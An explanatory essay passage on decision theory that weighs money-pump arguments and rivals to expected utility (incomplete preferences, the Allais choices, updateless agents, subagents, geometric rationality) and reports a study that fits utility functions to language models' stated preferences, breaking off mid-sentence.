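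The pump starts when someone offers to swap Grace's A for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. He then offers to swap her B for A−. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept that too. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the music school and a smaller grant, when she could have kept the larger one.

Ruth's preferences required her to pay, whereas Grace's only permit her to. Thornley pointed out that Grace can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She can still give up A for B, but she then can't trade B for A−, so she keeps B. Sami Petersen worked out a formal version of this reply for agents that plan ahead. If the reply works, Grace can leave A and B unranked without paying for something she could have had for free.

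The objection is that this makes her choices depend on the past. Gustafsson holds that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still get. Once Grace has B, she can no longer get A, and A− is no worse than B. Suppose Hugo has the same preferences as Grace but had B from the start. He faces the same choice between B and A−, yet the rule lets him take A− and forbids Grace to. It seems odd that an offer she can't go back to should matter.

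Taking earlier choices into account is odd, but it doesn't seem irrational. Grace's preferences leave her free to choose either B or A−, and she can use that freedom to avoid a loss. The rule never requires her to take something worse than another available option, because if it excludes A− on the grounds that A was better, it also excludes everything worse than A−. So she can look back at her earlier choices without acting against any preference she has now. Someone who thinks only the future can matter will still object, but that principle needs its own defence, and a person with incomplete preferences has good reason to doubt it.

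### The Allais choices

Independence is harder to defend by appeal to what people find reasonable. In 1953, Allais described two choices in which many people violate it. Yudkowsky uses a simplified version, in which anyone who doesn't win gets nothing:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

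Most people choose A in the first case and B in the second, but no utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million a utility of 1 and winning $5 million a utility of v, then choosing A in the first case requires 1 > 0.9v. Choosing B in the second requires 0.45v > 0.5, and doubling both sides gives 0.9v > 1, which contradicts the first requirement. This is true for any value of v, however much less someone values the fifth million than the first.

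The second choice gives the person a 50% chance of facing the first choice, and otherwise nothing. By independence, adding the same chance of nothing to both options shouldn't change which is better.

In another common version, the first choice is between one million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of one million. If we replace that with nothing in each, we get the second choice.

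Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump. Suppose Leo has them and sees a switch set to A. Someone will then toss a coin. If it lands heads, Leo gets nothing. If it lands tails, he gets whichever option from the first choice the switch shows. Before the toss he faces the second choice, so he pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, he faces the first choice, so he pays another cent to move it back. If it lands heads, he has wasted one cent. Either way, he would have done better to leave the switch alone.

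Leo could avoid this by looking ahead. He knows he would move the switch back after tails, so he has no reason to pay to move it to B. But we can change the offers so that looking ahead doesn't help. Suppose the switch starts at B, and Leo can move it to A for free after the toss. He expects to do this if the coin lands tails, which leaves him with a 50% chance of $1 million. Before the toss, he would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, so he pays a cent to lock the switch at B, even though he could get the same chance for free by leaving the switch alone.

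One defence of Leo is that getting nothing would feel much worse if he had turned down a certain million. "Nothing" would then be a different outcome in each choice, and he wouldn't be violating independence. Yudkowsky agrees that feelings matter, but he doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million, if the money would improve Leo's life. Certainty can also make it easier to plan, but Leo has little to plan in the minute before he learns what he has won.

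### Possibilities that didn't happen

Wei Dai found a different problem with independence in 2009. The axiom seems reasonable partly because only one result of a coin toss will be real. If Ana wins a cup of coffee, what she would have got had the coin landed the other way doesn't affect the coffee. But an agent can also be unsure who or where in the world it is, and then the possibilities can all be real at once.

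In Dai's example, someone copies a woman while she sleeps, and the original and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, button B gives her vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The woman wants at least one of them to get a vaccine that works, so she presses C.

It is hard to reach this answer by adding up utilities for each person she might be. "I get vaccine A" has no fixed utility, because its value depends on which vaccine the other woman gets. She could instead assign utilities to what happens to both of them. If exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to work, then buttons A and B each have a 50% chance of protecting somebody, while C is certain to. This gives the right answer, but the calculation doesn't use the probability that she is the original.

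We have just chosen C by maximising expected utility, so the example doesn't rule that out. It shows that being unsure who you are is different from holding a lottery ticket, and that an agent may need to consider what all its copies do together. Dai later proposed updateless decision theory, in which agents choose whole policies in advance.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant drew a much stronger conclusion in 2022, calling the idea of maximising expected utility a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that an agent stops caring about possibilities once its observations rule them out, which is not true of updateless agents.

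A well-known example shows why someone might want to be such an agent. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks Leo for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor gives him $1 million, but only if it predicts that he would have paid after tails. Suppose it lands tails. If Leo considers only what can still happen, he keeps his $50. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of

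½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $50 = $499,975

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Garrabrant thinks that agents able to examine and change themselves may become updateless, since they would choose this policy in advance. Many people think Leo should keep the $50 anyway, because after tails there is no million to be had.

Before the toss, an updateless agent with Leo's preferences in the Allais choices prefers the policy of taking B after tails. When the coin lands tails, the agent still gives weight to the possibility of heads, so it still compares a 45% chance of $5 million with a 50% chance of $1 million. It leaves the switch at B and has no reason to pay for a lock. The money pump for independence therefore doesn't work on it.

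An obvious reply is that updateless agents still maximise expected utility, but over policies instead of actions, as we did when we calculated the $499,975. Paying the predictor doesn't violate independence, even though Leo prefers $50 to nothing and the possibility of heads reverses his choice. The axiom applies only when both options are mixed with the same third lottery, and here Leo gets $1 million on heads under one policy and nothing under the other.

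Garrabrant accepted that updateless decision theory normally uses expected utility, but he saw no reason why it has to. Every policy leads to a lottery over outcomes. An updateless agent could rank those lotteries in a way that violates independence and follow the policy that leads to its favourite. The reply shows that an updateless agent can maximise expected utility, but Garrabrant needs only the claim that it doesn't have to, and he seems right about that.

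His claim about every argument for utility is too broad, however. Ruth's case involves no coin toss, and her cycle would leave an updateless agent without a favourite policy, since for each of the three cups, it would prefer another. A person might also accept independence because it seems true, without relying on money pumps. Another commenter raised a different difficulty, that an agent choosing one policy for its whole life makes only one decision, so that decision has little to be consistent with. Garrabrant agreed, and found it strange that people had built updateless decision theory on expected utility.

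### Keeping to a plan

In *On The Independence Axiom* (March 2026), Kendiukhov urged LessWrong's readers to give up expected utility altogether. He compares independence with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from the other postulates. They eventually discovered that geometry is consistent without it, and Kendiukhov thinks decision theory is also consistent without independence.

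His main argument uses Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what can still happen. But Leo can avoid the switch pump just by carrying out his plans. He can decide on B before the toss and refuse to move the switch afterwards, even though he would choose A if offered the first choice on its own. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990.

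Thornley objected in the comments, using an argument from Gustafsson's book. After tails, either Leo still prefers A to B, and keeping to his plan means acting against that preference, or he has come to prefer B and has abandoned the preferences he was supposed to be defending. Kendiukhov answered that an agent can have a single, unchanging preference about how the whole series of events goes. Another commenter asked in what sense Leo would prefer A to B if he chose B after the toss, and was told that he would choose A in a one-off choice between the two.

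That reply is consistent, but it makes Leo's choice depend on when he began to plan. After tails, he takes B if he heard about the game before the toss, but A if he heard about it only after the coin landed. One commenter disliked resolute choice for this reason. Grace's choices also depend on her past, but her rule never requires her to reject something she prefers. Leo has to do that, unless his preferences have changed. Giving up independence therefore seems to have a bigger drawback than giving up completeness, though neither exposes a careful agent to a money pump.

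Kendiukhov also argues that the Allais choices are rational because an agent should consider everything it might get, taking risks when it has a large safety net and being careful when it doesn't. A commenter noticed that people in the Allais experiment do the opposite: they choose the safer option when both options include an 89% chance of a million, and the riskier one when that 89% chance pays nothing. The safety net therefore can't justify their choices, and a defender of Allais has to explain why certainty itself is so valuable.

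Thornley suggested disappointment, as in the defence of Leo above. Kendiukhov answered that if any feeling can create a new outcome, no behaviour could violate independence, and the axiom would be empty. One commenter suggested testing this by offering people the same gambles on behalf of a charity, without ever letting them find out what it receives, so that they would have no bad news to be disappointed by. One person said they would still choose the certain million first and the five-million gamble second, but would take the risky option both times if the prizes were $10 and $50 for a friend. Nobody in the discussion knew of a proper study.

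Kendiukhov proposes replacing expected utility with an approach from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. If you bet all your money on a fair coin that increases it by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails, each toss raises your expected wealth by 5%. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep playing you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Average wealth across many players grows only because a few become enormously rich. Ergodicity economics recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of one player's wealth.

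Several commenters doubted that this conflicts with independence. When bets multiply wealth, maximising the growth rate is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so an agent that does this has an ordinary VNM utility function. Kendiukhov replied that under the programme, an agent should ignore risk when bets add or subtract fixed amounts, so the correct function depends on the kind of bet. His critic answered that someone with a logarithmic function also nearly ignores risk when fixed bets are small compared with her wealth, and that she would be right to fear large ones because they could ruin her. The critic seems to have the better argument on the cases they discussed. The coin is a good reason not to maximise expected money, which most defenders of expected utility already agree one shouldn't do.

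### From avoiding exploitation to maximising

Even if every money pump worked, it wouldn't follow that capable agents behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this inference for AI systems that are at least roughly as capable as humans. It needs three claims:

- A series of trades can exploit any agent that violates one of the axioms.
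- These AI systems won't be open to such exploitation.
- Knowing that they act as if maximising expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

Bales rejects all three. The first fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. If it still prefers A to B after paying one cent for A, it will pay that cent to avoid any chance of C, whether 10% or one in a billion. That may be strange, but the agent gets a lower risk for its money, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. The preference might even be sensible if C were infinitely bad.

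This gap is fairly easy to repair, because mathematicians have models of agents that violate continuity, and we could also assume continuity to keep our model simple. Bales also mentions Thornley's doubts about completeness, but suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict an AI system's behaviour.

The second claim assumes that being exploitable is a serious handicap. But many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like Ruth's, and their companies still survive in competitive markets. An exploiter has to know an agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. Someone who meets all these conditions could often lie to the agent or threaten it instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent from lies or threats.

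Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. An AI system might save more money by working on its understanding of the stock market than by making its preferences consistent. Maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation if the system has a detailed model of the world. Suppose also that a system with a cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A removes the cycle in its successor by making it prefer A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which its builder considers a change for the worse. Bales expects at most some pressure on AI systems to approximate expected utility maximisation, mainly in common situations and in those where exploitation is a real danger.

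Competition might not favour agents that maximise expected utility. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post asked whether AI agents that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a free market. Another replied that it depends on how we measure success. Agents that maximise expected resources will do best if we measure expected resources, but other agents might do best on a different measure, such as what a typical agent ends up with.

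The failure of the third claim seems the most serious, because better money-pump arguments wouldn't fix it. Shah's construction showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't predict anything until we know something about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. Bales suggests that we might learn this by studying current training methods, or by arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple goals. He thinks such knowledge might tell us more than expected utility theory does, but he would keep the theory as one model among several.

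## Which decision theories could replace expected utility?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes several rivals to expected utility theory. Philosophers and economists built them to handle infinite values, goods that nobody can rank, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Writers on rationalist forums have added others, often because they were thinking about minds whose parts want different things. The most modest of these proposals changes only what an agent assigns its numbers to.

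### Values for events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski accepts most of the usual theory but argues against a version he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent's utility function gives every world a number, and a computer could calculate that number from the description. If Ana cares about beauty, her function has to identify beauty from a list of particle positions. Her function also stops working if physicists discover that the world isn't made of particles, as happened to de Blanc's agent.

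Demski prefers a framework that Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, in which an agent assigns values to events. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as rain tomorrow, and the agent can combine events using "and", "or" and "not". If A and B can't both happen, the value of "A or B" has to be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

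V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose Ana values a dry picnic at 10 and a wet one at 2, and thinks tomorrow's picnic has a 75% chance of staying dry. She should then value the picnic at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. She could also divide the dry picnic into a calm one worth 12 and a windy one worth 6. These values are consistent with the original 10 if she thinks a dry picnic is twice as likely to be calm as windy, because (2 × 12 + 6)/3 = 10.

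Ana could keep dividing events like this forever without reaching a complete description of the world, and the theory doesn't need one. Under reductive utility, the value of a picnic comes from the values of all the worlds in which she has it. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, neither the general event nor the detailed one is more basic, and the equation only requires their values to be consistent with each other. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about events like picnics.

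He also objects to the requirement that a computer could calculate the utility of a world. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pushing a button, on any day, and −10 if it never pushes it. We can describe each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent pushes the button and a 0 on every other day. No program can calculate this utility, although the preferences look simple. Given an endless string of zeros, the program would have to output −10 after reading some finite number of digits, say a thousand. It would then also output −10 for a string in which the 1 comes on day 1,001, even though that world is worth 10.

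A computable utility function therefore can't depend too much on what happens in the very distant future. A supporter of reductive utility might be glad to exclude such preferences, since an agent that always waits one more day ends up with −10. Demski thinks they may be legitimate, and he shows that an agent can act on them without evaluating whole worlds. The agent only needs to assign a probability to ever pushing the button. Suppose it initially assigns 10% to never pushing, 45% to pushing on the first day, 22.5% to pushing on the second, and so on, halving each day.

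| Days gone by without a push | Chance it will ever push | Value of its situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8 |
| 1 | 82% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.6 |

The agent can compute each row with a little arithmetic and never has to inspect an endless string. Pushing now is worth 10, more than any value in the table, so the agent pushes the button on the first day.

This is an easy case, because the agent gains nothing by waiting. Demski prefers a more ambitious version based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit. Demski admits that if waiting had real benefits, the agent might put off pushing the button forever, believing every day that it would soon stop waiting.

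A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that changing concepts are a real problem but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework was neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. The framework doesn't specify the language in which an agent describes events, or how the agent should revise its values as it learns. The reviewer noted that infra-Bayesian physicalism also deals with changing concepts and keeps a utility function, although it replaces ordinary expected values and has its own drawbacks. As for the button, the reviewer doubted that we need preferences that no computer can calculate. The criticism that the framework is insufficient seems the more serious one, because an agent that values events will have to translate its goal into new concepts, as de Blanc's agent did, if the events it cares about turn out to be confused.

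Valuing events makes it easier for two agents to share a goal. Dan and Fay can both value their daughter's recovery without agreeing on a complete physical description of her. But it doesn't help us compare their utilities. If we multiply all of Dan's values by the same positive number or add a constant to them, the averaging equation still holds, so his values and Fay's have no common unit, just as with VNM utilities.

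### Several utility functions at once

Demski's agent still gives each event one number. Grace, who can't rank music school against law school, doesn't seem to have such a number for each of them. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed how to represent preferences like hers if we give up only completeness. Instead of one utility function, the agent has a set of them, and it prefers A to B exactly when

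EU(A) > EU(B) for every function in the set.

Two functions are enough for Grace. The table adds a joint degree in music and law.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Music with a $10,000 grant | 10 | 5 |
| Music with a $9,900 grant | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| Law | 5 | 10 |
| Joint degree | 7 | 7 |

Both functions rank the larger grant higher, so Grace prefers it. They rank music and law differently, whichever grant she gets. Each function satisfies the independence axiom, so if both rank two options the same way, they still do after we mix each option with the same third one.

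A set of functions describes Grace's preferences, but she also needs a rule for choosing when the functions rank her options differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the functions to members of a committee. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule lets her choose any option that at least one member ranks first, which here means law or music with the larger grant. Aumann suggested a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. That rule also permits the joint degree, since the first member prefers music to it and the second prefers law. However, if Grace can toss a coin between music and law, the toss is worth 7.5 to both members. Both then prefer the toss to the joint degree, so Aumann's rule excludes the degree too.

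Uncertainty creates a harder problem for people who accept sets of utility functions, because they must decide whether an agent should evaluate whole gambles or consider each possible result separately. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the music school's offer and which gets the law school's, then adds $100 to the right envelope. Both of Grace's functions give the left envelope an expected utility of 7.5 and the right one slightly more, so under both Levi's rule and Aumann's rule she should take the right one. But she knows that if she could see inside the envelopes, she would have no preference between them, however the coin had landed. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a rule called deferentialism that takes this into account. It lets Grace use whichever function most favours the left envelope, which is the first if that envelope contains music and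 the second if it contains law, so she may take either envelope.

When the functions rank two options the same way, nobody has to decide how many units on one scale are worth a unit on the other. Sen's method of comparing people is similar, since it ranks two options only if the ranking is the same at every exchange rate in a range. But when the functions rank the options differently, Grace's preferences don't determine what she should do, and those are the cases where she most wants advice.

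### A market of two traders

The AI researcher John Wentworth took the committee more literally. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that we can model any agent with consistent but incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. If one subagent wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms, both would accept a pizza with both toppings, but one of them would veto any swap of one topping for the other. Unlike Grace, who could choose either school, this committee keeps what it already has when its members disagree. If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some finite committee can reproduce those preferences.

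Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Suppose Mara and Noel trade peppers and mushrooms. Mara ranks holdings of p peppers and m mushrooms by p × p × m, and Noel ranks them by p × m × m, so she cares more about peppers and he cares more about mushrooms. One trader has 100 of each, and the other has one of each. An outsider offers 20 peppers for 15 mushrooms.

If Mara is rich, the trade raises her score from 1,000,000 to 120 × 120 × 85 = 1,224,000, and she accepts. If Noel is rich, the trade lowers his score from 1,000,000 to 120 × 85 × 85 = 867,000, and he refuses. The poorer trader has too little to change either result. The market owns the same goods in both cases but accepts the trade in only one, so no utility function over its total stock of goods can represent its choices.

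Even if we include who owns what in the description of each outcome, the market still has no preference between Mara being rich and Noel being rich, because Mara would veto any change that simply gave her wealth to Noel, and he would veto the reverse. Wentworth thought many systems were like this, including people. A person's choices often depend on how she reached her present situation, and he guessed that several negotiating subagents would describe her better than a single utility function.

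### Would the subagents sign a contract?

Another AI researcher, Nate Soares, persuaded Wentworth that he had overlooked what agents can gain by agreeing in advance. Suppose Mara and Noel know that a stranger will toss a coin. On heads he will offer to give Mara $1 million and take $1 from Noel, and on tails he will offer the reverse. If they wait for the toss, whoever would lose the dollar will veto the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each has an even chance of $1 million and risks only a dollar.

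Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that subagents will generally have a reason to make such agreements, and that these agreements will turn them into a single utility maximiser. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping.

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
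| Utility for John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Each could give up his veto. Whether this helps them both depends on how often each change comes up.

Suppose John and David have a 25% chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 75% chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. If both simply give up their vetoes, David loses, because he will probably have to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a partly random contract, in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one third.

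| Agreement | Final topping | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% mushroom, 75% anchovy | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 25% anchovy, 75% pepperoni | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| The random contract | 75% anchovy, 25% pepperoni | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The random contract leaves the chance of anchovy at 75% and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so both John and David gain. A single agent might choose the same result if its utility function counted David's numbers twice and John's once, which would give anchovy and pepperoni 7 each and mushroom 4. That agent would always swap mushroom for anchovy and wouldn't care how often it swapped anchovy for pepperoni.

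John and David have therefore reached a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem, but they still haven't compared their enjoyment of pizza. Both would be better off than without a contract if David gave up his veto with any probability between one sixth and two thirds. David wants a low probability and John wants a high one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this leaves a bargaining problem, and the subagents must solve it before they can act as one agent.

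Elliott Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument works only for agents that veto each trade without looking ahead. Suppose an agent has mushroom and knows that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni. It can reject any series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It will then accept both trades and get the pepperoni, and its preferences can stay incomplete. If the agent doesn't know about the second offer, it won't notice that it missed anything, so it will have no reason to change its preferences.

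Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing exactly which offers it will get. In the random contract example, for instance, John and David know only the probabilities. But Thornley's approach seems to work there too if the agent compares policies instead of individual trades. Keeping both vetoes gives expected utilities of 2.5 and 1.25, while another policy gives 2.75 and 1.5, so the agent can rule out the first policy without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

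Both sides may then be partly right. If an agent can randomise and never chooses a policy when another would score higher on every one of its utility functions, its choice will maximise some weighted sum of those functions. In a single, fully specified problem, we couldn't distinguish it from an agent with one utility function. But it doesn't have to use the same weights in the next problem, or change its preferences between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell show that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to coordinate its choices, but not that it will acquire a permanent utility function.

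Wentworth and Lorell's argument has other gaps, several of which they point out. If John and David have different beliefs about which offers are coming, there may be no contract that both want, though bets might make up for this. John and David also have to think ahead when they sign the contract and then ignore the future when they trade. Contracts also take resources to arrange. One commenter compared the parts of a mind to distant medieval villages, which could trade only through a long chain of intermediaries who each had to benefit. Wentworth and Lorell say that if economists are right that most markets don't behave like a single agent, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

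### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, who thinks it was a mistake to require expected utility maximisation, also lets one agent have several utility functions. His proposal, which he calls geometric rationality, combines them in a way that gives a complete ranking. Each function takes values between 0 and 1 and has a weight, and the weights total 1. The agent ranks lotteries by

G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ

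This is a weighted geometric average of the expected utilities. For two utility functions with equal weights, it is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. An ordinary VNM agent is the special case with only one utility function.

Suppose the first function gives option A a value of 1 and option B a value of 0, and the second function gives A 0 and B 1. The geometric average for either option is √(1 × 0) = 0. A fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.5 on each function, so its geometric average is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent therefore strictly prefers the toss to both A and B.

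The independence axiom forbids this. Since the agent is indifferent between A and B, it should also be indifferent between an equal mix of A with B and an equal mix of B with B. The first mix is the coin toss and the second is B, but the agent prefers the toss. Nash's bargaining solution led Ann and Ben to prefer a lottery in the same way. Garrabrant applies the product to the parts of a single agent, which he thinks should treat each other fairly.

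The next table gives the geometric averages after two changes to the first function. Both changes are positive affine transformations, so they don't affect which option scores highest under that function alone.

| Option | Original | First function multiplied by 10 | First function plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.87 |

Multiplying the first function by 10 multiplies every average by about 3.2, so the agent makes the same choices. (We can always shrink the numbers again to fit between 0 and 1.) Adding 1 to the first function changes the best option from the toss to B. The first function now gives A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 1, so B seems reasonably good for the first part of the agent. The second part still gets nothing under A, so the agent favours the second part.

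The agent therefore needs a zero point and a weight for each part's utility, but not a common unit. It still compares the parts' gains and losses, but as percentages, which depend on where each zero is set. With equal weights, a 10% rise in one part's expected utility makes up for a 9% fall in the other's.

Garrabrant admitted that he didn't know where the zeros should come from and had no complete theory. In a bargain between two people, the zero can be what each would get without an agreement. This is harder to apply to the parts of one person, which can't leave each other. The zero is also hard to set for three or more separate people, because two might still cooperate when the third refuses.

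### The couple who might move to California

Garrabrant's main example against independence is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then they learn that Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, where he would like to live far more than in either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already gains so much from the chance of California.

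Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit his description:

| City | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 |
| Boston | 3 | 3 |
| California | 3 | 10 |

Without the job, the geometric averages are √(4 × 1) = 2 for Atlanta and √(3 × 3) = 3 for Boston. With an 80% chance of the job, the couple compares two plans:

- California if possible, otherwise Atlanta: Alice expects 3.2 and Bob expects 8.2, so the average is 5.12.
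- California if possible, otherwise Boston: Alice expects 3 and Bob expects 8.6, so the average is 5.08.

The chance of California reverses the couple's choice between the other two cities, which violates independence. If they added their utilities, they would prefer Boston in both cases.

If Bob doesn't get the job, an updateless couple won't pay to switch to Boston, because they still count what he would have gained in California. Bob may find this hard to accept, since he has lost the job he wanted and also has to live in the city he likes less. One commenter thought it would be more natural to do more for whichever spouse actually has the worse luck. Whether people agree with Garrabrant or the commenter depends on whether they judge fairness by what everyone expected beforehand or by what everyone gets.

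Another critic suggested that the couple could keep an ordinary utility function by making it depend on facts such as whether Bob got an offer. "Atlanta after losing the job" would then be a different outcome from "Atlanta" and could have a different value. This explains their choice when the chance of the job is 80%. But at 50%, the averages would be 4.39 for the plan with Atlanta and 4.42 for the plan with Boston, so they would choose Boston after losing the same job. The function would therefore have to depend on how likely the job had been, as well as on what happened. An agent's preferences between outcomes would then change with its beliefs, which is why the critic disliked geometric rationality.

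*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* applies an idea of Garrabrant's to whole economies. Someone who is very worried about a flood may spend much of her money preparing for one. If no flood comes, she has less money left and so less influence over what the economy produces. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes the economy's preferences about what happens in dry years, which violates independence. Even so, economies get better at getting things done over time. The post presents this only as a possible example of a stable alternative to a VNM agent, but it shows that an agent can violate independence without being confused. The example also seems less open to Bob's complaint, since the worried person chose to spend her money rather than having it taken from her.

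### Agents made of agents

In his 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a more general theory of agents made of smaller agents. "Scale-free" means that the same theory should describe a part of a mind, a whole person and an organisation. Ngo objected that expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, although people express both in the same concepts and revise both when those concepts change. He wanted to combine expected utility theory's account of bargaining with active inference, an idea from neuroscience.

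In active inference, an agent tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it observes, either by changing its prediction or by changing the world. For example, the human body "predicts" a temperature of about 37 °C and shivers if it gets too cold. A goal is a prediction that the agent holds on to and acts to make true, so goals and beliefs take the same form.

The different predictions can conflict. Suppose one part of a person predicts a bedroom at 20 °C, which is comfortable for reading, and another predicts 16 °C, which is better for sleeping. Models of active inference commonly multiply each squared error by a weight called its precision, which represents how firmly the agent holds the prediction. If the weights are 3 and 1, the person chooses the temperature T that minimises

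3(T − 20)² + (T − 16)²

The answer is 19 °C. This is again a weighted sum, and the precisions act as an exchange rate between the parts. If the reading part could raise its weight to 7, the room would warm to 19.5 °C.

Ngo proposed that the parts should bargain, an approach he calls coalitional agency. They might agree on 20 °C in the evening and 16 °C at night, which suits both better than 19 °C all the time. He also wanted procedures that give the parts no reason to misrepresent what they want, and suggested using prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values.

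This is a research programme and not yet a decision theory, because it has no axioms for deriving what a coalition will choose. We therefore can't yet test it on cases such as the Allais choices. The demand for honesty may also be hard to meet. Ann or Ben could gain by lying under each of the four rules they considered for their holiday, so Ngo would have to restrict what the parts can want or use a different kind of rule.

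An auction would let the parts show how much they want something by how much they bid, but each part needs a budget. A part with twice the budget can win twice as often without caring more about the results. Someone, or some process such as evolution or training, has to set the budgets. Giving every part the same budget would treat their demands as equally important, which is the same kind of decision as putting Ana's and Ben's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

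## What would a replacement have to provide for AI agents?

Developers can partly choose how an AI agent weighs its goals, so the choice between expected utility and its rivals is a practical one for them. It helps to know first whether current systems already choose as if they had utility functions. If they do, a replacement has to displace a pattern of choice that training produces unintentionally.

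### Do language models have utility functions?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further to be helpful. Nobody writes a utility function into them, but in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for one. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

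A model's answers can vary when someone repeats a question, so they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

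The fitted utilities also predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fit, and were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random. As models became more capable, the value they gave a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

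These results fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern picture surprisingly well, but a forced choice can't show that a model's preferences are complete. When some models had no clear favourite, they always answered "A", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50–50 choice, and treated the result as indifference. Grace's missing preference between music school and law school would produce the same 50–50 result. To distinguish indifference from a missing preference, we would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model then always chose it.

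### Ten lives for one

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. For each country X, they fitted the curve

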